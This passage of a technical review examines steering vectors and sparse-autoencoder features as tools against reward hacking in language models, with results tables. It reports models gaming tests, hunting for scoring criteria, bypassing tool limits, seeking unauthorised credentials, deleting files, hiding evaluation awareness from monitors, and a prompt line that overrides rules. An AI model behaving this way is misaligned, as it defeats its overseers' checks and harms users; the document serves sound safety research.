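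They applied these directions in three ways. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, $h$ the activation vector and $p = v\cdot h$ the reading along $v$, the operations are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{addition:}\quad & h \leftarrow h + s\,v\\
\text{cap:}\quad & h \leftarrow h - \max(0,\;p-\tau)\,v\\
\text{floor:}\quad & h \leftarrow h + \max(0,\;\tau-p)\,v
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the readings on three tokens are 3, −2 and −10. Addition with $s=-6$ changes them to −3, −8 and −16. A cap at $\tau=-8$ changes them to −8, −8 and −10, so the last token is unchanged. A floor at 0 gives 3, 0 and 0. Capping suits this behaviour because hacks seem to follow spikes in the reading. The highest reading along $u$ shortly before a tool call predicted a hack better than the average did.

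In the test, the model attempted 30 impossible tasks and the 30 original problems, twice each. The table shows the results for some of the settings.

| Intervention | Hacked the tests | Submitted honestly | Solved the original problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Written specification in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| $u$, capped at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| $u$, capped at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
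| $u$, capped at −12 | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| $u$, added with $s=-6$ | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Optimised vector, capped at −8 | 2% | 75% | 63% |
| Optimised vector, added at strength 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Specification vector, floor of 16.5 | 10% | 58% | 73% |

Steering cut the number of hacks from 16 in 60 runs to none, one or two, a drop far too large to be chance. Smaller differences mean little, because a single run changes a rate by 1.7 percentage points. With the optimised vector, the model's solve rate on the original problems was 82%, which is four more solutions than it found without steering. The rate was 72% with the same vector at a slightly higher strength, and 82% with a weak floor that hardly reduced hacking.

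It is harder to judge whether the model changed only in the intended way. Meek and colleagues found that steering away from $u$ also pushes the model towards finishing its turn, because the model usually submits just after declining to hack. Finishing is right when the task is impossible, but the same push could make the model give up early on a hard, solvable task. The solve rates are evidence against a large effect of this kind, but a loss of several points could easily go unnoticed in 60 runs.

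### Finding the direction in time

Readings along $u$ tended to rise before the model wrote the hacking code, so a monitor could give some warning of an individual hack. But finding $u$ required transcripts in which the model had already hacked. A developer can collect those in testing if the behaviour occurs there and somebody recognises it. The language model that labelled hacks also made mistakes. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed hacks and false alarms, was 0.784 out of 1 when compared with human labels.

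With a dictionary, a developer doesn't need examples, because it can look for features about a concept before the model has acted on it. Anthropic tried this while training Claude Mythos Preview and described the results in April 2026 in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks. It listed concepts such as reward hacking and deception, and used pairs of contrasting texts to find SAE features for them. It then sampled transcripts from post-training, the stage that includes RL, and flagged any in which a feature's peak activation would rank in the top 1% of a reference set.

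In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired as the model searched the file system for the criteria used to score its task, which it eventually found. In another, features for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security fired as the model got round a limit on its tools. The features also fired when the model merely read about a concept or wrote fiction about it, so Anthropic had to filter the transcripts before people reviewed them. These cases show that dictionary features can catch misbehaviour during training, but not how much misbehaviour they missed.

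### Steering in the wrong direction

The system card also gives a clear reason for caution about the second premise. In one session, an early version of Mythos Preview searched for login credentials it had no permission to use, while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Suppressing the feature reduced the credential searching, and the model pursued its task by ordinary means. But moderately amplifying the feature also reduced it, because the model stopped, called the task unsafe and refused.

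In other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad action and stronger amplification led to refusal. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both an action and its wrongness, with the idea of the action becoming more prominent at low strength and its wrongness dominating at high strength. A developer who tested only one strength could reach the opposite conclusion about what the feature does from one who tested only the other. The label "unsafe code" fits both effects, so a developer couldn't use it to predict which would occur.

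Directions that seem harmless can also have unwanted effects. Steering the same model towards calm and relaxation made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering it towards frustration or paranoia had the reverse effect.

The reward-hacking direction also affected behaviour outside programming. Meek and colleagues had Qwen write short stories in which a character is asked a question and an honest answer would be against the character's interests. In one, a man has posted a broken stereo back to the manufacturer after the warranty ended, and an agent asks whether it worked before he shipped it. Across six such scenarios, the character lied 33% of the time without steering and 56% of the time with strong steering towards hacking. With equally strong steering away from hacking, the character lied 27% of the time, but with 120 stories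 at each strength, that drop could be chance.

The direction therefore seems to include something broader than cheating on tests, perhaps deception or trickery in general. Less lying would be a welcome side effect in an assistant, but not when it is helping a novelist whose characters need to lie. The effect also varied with the premise of the story. When the premise was an exaggerated CV, the character lied in 14 of 20 stories without steering and in 18 of 20 when the model was steered away from hacking. This increase may also be due to chance, but it is a reason not to treat $u$ as a general control for honesty.

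Capping is meant to limit side effects by changing fewer tokens and changing them less, but it had no visible advantage over addition in these results. Adding $u$ with $s=-6$ eliminated hacking with 77% of the original problems solved, compared with 72% for the cap at −12. Lowering a cap also makes it act on more tokens, so the strongest caps are less selective.

### New inputs and further training

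To test whether the directions worked outside programming, Meek and colleagues used prompts from School of Reward Hacks, a collection of tasks in ordinary language that a model can game. They used 91 prompts to choose new strengths and thresholds, and tested on 309 others. Without steering, the model hacked 42% of the time. Adding $u$ reduced that to 28% and lowered the share of unusable answers from 4% to 1%.

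The optimised vector from the programming tasks reduced hacking to 23%, but 11% of the answers were unusable. Its training sentences had included a promise to submit honestly if the task was impossible, which makes no sense in tasks with nothing to submit. When the researchers trained a new vector on sentences that only rejected cheating, hacking fell to 12% at one strength. At a higher strength it fell to 6%, but 11% of the answers were again unusable.

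The directions transferred, but less completely than on the original tasks and only after retuning. On the programming tasks, $s=-6$ eliminated hacking, while the 28% here required $s=-24$. A deployed agent moves between kinds of task without warning, so a developer would need one setting that works for all of them or a reliable way to switch between settings.

Further training is a more serious problem. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview at different stages and found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training. It also found no clear relation between how much a feature's activity changed and the effect of steering with it. A developer would therefore have to retest the features after each round of training, even if they still fired on the same text.

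The closest thing to a production example of steering features strengthened by training involves evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Anthropic found that features related to evaluations became more active during the post-training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. Steering against those features and some related vectors made the model say less often that it might be in a test. Post-training combines several methods, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of RL.

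Steering a model to talk less about being tested may not stop it from recognising a test. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that similar steering in that later model reduced what it said about being tested but had little effect on its unspoken awareness. A developer who checked only what the model said would therefore think the steering had worked. Misaligned behaviour also rose modestly, mostly through cooperation with misuse. Anthropic suggested that the model may behave worse when it believes a situation is real, or that it may use its suspicion of a test to recognise misuse, in which case the steering damaged a useful defence.

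### Prompting and simpler directions

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made the standard comparison between SAE steering and its rivals. They asked two sizes of Gemma 2 to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated instructions. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

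$$\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f},$$

so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero overall. Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods could detect the concept in a text. In the detection column, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Small trained adapter (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Vector trained both to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
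| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Prompting won easily, and the difference between two averages beat SAE features at both tasks. The last two rows show that choosing features with labelled examples made them much better at detection but no better at steering. With every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions.

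Feature labels are partly responsible for the weak results of SAE steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, SAE steering performed almost as well as an adapter after the researchers matched features to the topic tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. But they kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags from each site, so they tested the concepts that the dictionary represented best. A developer trying to stop reward hacking has to work with that concept, which the dictionary may represent poorly. The researchers describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful in research than in production.

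SAE features do better in some narrower comparisons. In *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026), steering with features for the target language raised accuracy on a multilingual task from 54.5% to 65.8%, and other SAE variants did better still. Applying the same selection procedure directly to the coordinates of the residual stream gave a smaller gain, but single coordinates are a weak baseline because superposition mixes many features in each one. In an example from *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a model unexpectedly mixed Chinese into an English answer, and suppressing one feature for Chinese removed the Chinese text. A single feature is a natural fit for a fault like this, which is easy to describe and visible in the output.

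Prompting is again the strongest baseline for reward hacking. The written specification cut hacking to 2% without any access to the model's activations. Meek and colleagues argue that prompts are fragile. When they added a sentence to each task telling the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that any rule preventing this did not apply, most of the improvement disappeared. This is a real weakness, but they did not test the steered models with the same sentence. Steering might resist it, since a user can't turn off a cap with a prompt, or the sentence might lead the model to hack in a way that the direction doesn't capture.

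Steering has already been used in a commercial product. *Behold Mythos!* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's usefulness for building highly capable AI. Its methods included steering vectors, altered prompts and small trained adapters, and it did not notify users when it applied them. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company changed this within 48 hours after a strong public reaction. Affected requests now go to an older model, and the user can see the switch. Users can read a refusal or notice a change of model, but they can't tell when a vector is making the answers worse, which is a side effect for them even if the vector works precisely.

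### Features as a guide to training

Developers can also use features to decide how to train a model, rather than to intervene while it runs. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked a large Qwen model as it was trained with GRPO to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. They ran the game transcripts through a separate model, Gemma 3, and used an SAE with about 262,000 features to turn Gemma's activations into descriptions of the text. They then looked for features that became more or less common during training.

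Single features were often uninformative, so a language model grouped those with similar meanings. For 26 of 29 groups, a description of the trend helped another language model tell early samples from late ones. The groups included self-correction mid-thought and a growing habit of playing Napoleon. The analysis also revealed a form of reward hacking in which the model extended rewarded behaviours to similar actions that earned no reward. Three developers of the game environment rated 85% of the grouped findings as helpful, compared with 63% for single features. However, user studies suggested that interesting-looking findings can make people worse at understanding the model.

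The features in this study come from Gemma, so nobody can use them to steer the Qwen model directly. Yan and colleagues instead added some of what they learned from the features to an untrained agent's prompt, and its game score rose by 14.2%.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, go further and use features to change the reward. They begin with a model tuned by RL on human preferences and try to work out what it learned to value. If $\pi_R$ is the tuned model and $\pi_B$ the base model, the implied reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is, up to a scale factor,

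$$R(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_R(y\mid x)}{\pi_B(y\mid x)} + \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect their ranking. If tuning made one answer eight times as likely and left another's probability unchanged, the first answer's reward is higher by $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$. Beigi and colleagues estimate this reward by training a separate network to pick the tuned model's answer from among base-model answers. An SAE on the network's last layer splits the reward into a sum of contributions from features. The researchers flag a feature if it raises the reward on known examples of hacking and its contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal.

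One of their four remedies is to retrain the model on the unflagged part of the reward minus a multiple $\eta$ of the flagged part. Suppose a long answer scores 2 for accuracy, 1 for clarity and 3 for length, while a short one scores 2.5, 1 and 0.5. The long answer has the higher total, 6 to 4. If length is the flagged feature and $\eta=0.5$, the long answer's score becomes 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 and the short answer's becomes 3.5 − 0.25 = 3.25, so the short answer now scores higher.

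The reconstructed rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.89 or higher, and the flagged features identified hacked answers with over 90% precision. Retraining reduced hacking and kept the model's other abilities within 3% of their original level. But the features belong to the network that estimates the reward, not to the language model. A few of them might explain what training rewarded even if the resulting behaviour is spread across thousands of features in the language model.

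Training a language model against its internal features carries an extra risk, because the training can shift the model's representations until a monitor no longer detects what it was built to detect. Anthropic corrected some training problems that it had found using features, but never used the features' activity as a training signal.

### Condensation is neither necessary nor sufficient

A behaviour can be controlled even if it hasn't condensed into a small set of features. In the earlier example of a behaviour spread over 200 small contributions to an internal score, subtracting 3 takes the score from 12 to 9, below the threshold of 10, and stops the behaviour. On a prompt where the score reached 20, subtracting 3 would fail, but capping the score at 9 would still work. The reward-hacking results could be a similar case, since one direction was enough to suppress the behaviour and nobody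 has counted the features that produce it.

A condensed behaviour may also be impossible to control acceptably. Suppose a single feature leads a programming agent to edit test files. If every hack depends on those edits, ablating the feature ends the hacking, but it also stops the agent from writing legitimate tests. The third premise then fails even though the behaviour depends on only one feature. The other premises could fail too. The developer might find the feature too late, its effect might reverse at another strength or change with the next round of training, or a sentence in the prompt might control the behaviour better.

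Condensation would still help, because a small set of dictionary features would let a person see what they were adjusting. Successful steering doesn't guarantee that. When Meek and colleagues checked which words their directions promote, $u$ gave "trick" and "disguised". The optimised vector, which had the best results, gave the digits 1 to 4 in one direction and "printStats" in the other. The researchers accept that their optimised vectors are hard to interpret. A developer would therefore have little basis for predicting where these vectors might fail.

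The other benefit is stronger assurance that the behaviour is gone. Steering can leave the features behind a behaviour active but outweigh them, and an unusual input might bring the behaviour back. Ablating a small set that had passed the removal test would remove what RL added, at least on inputs like those in the test. Developers can do without that assurance if they only want to suppress a nuisance, but it matters a great deal if they rely on the intervention as a safeguard.
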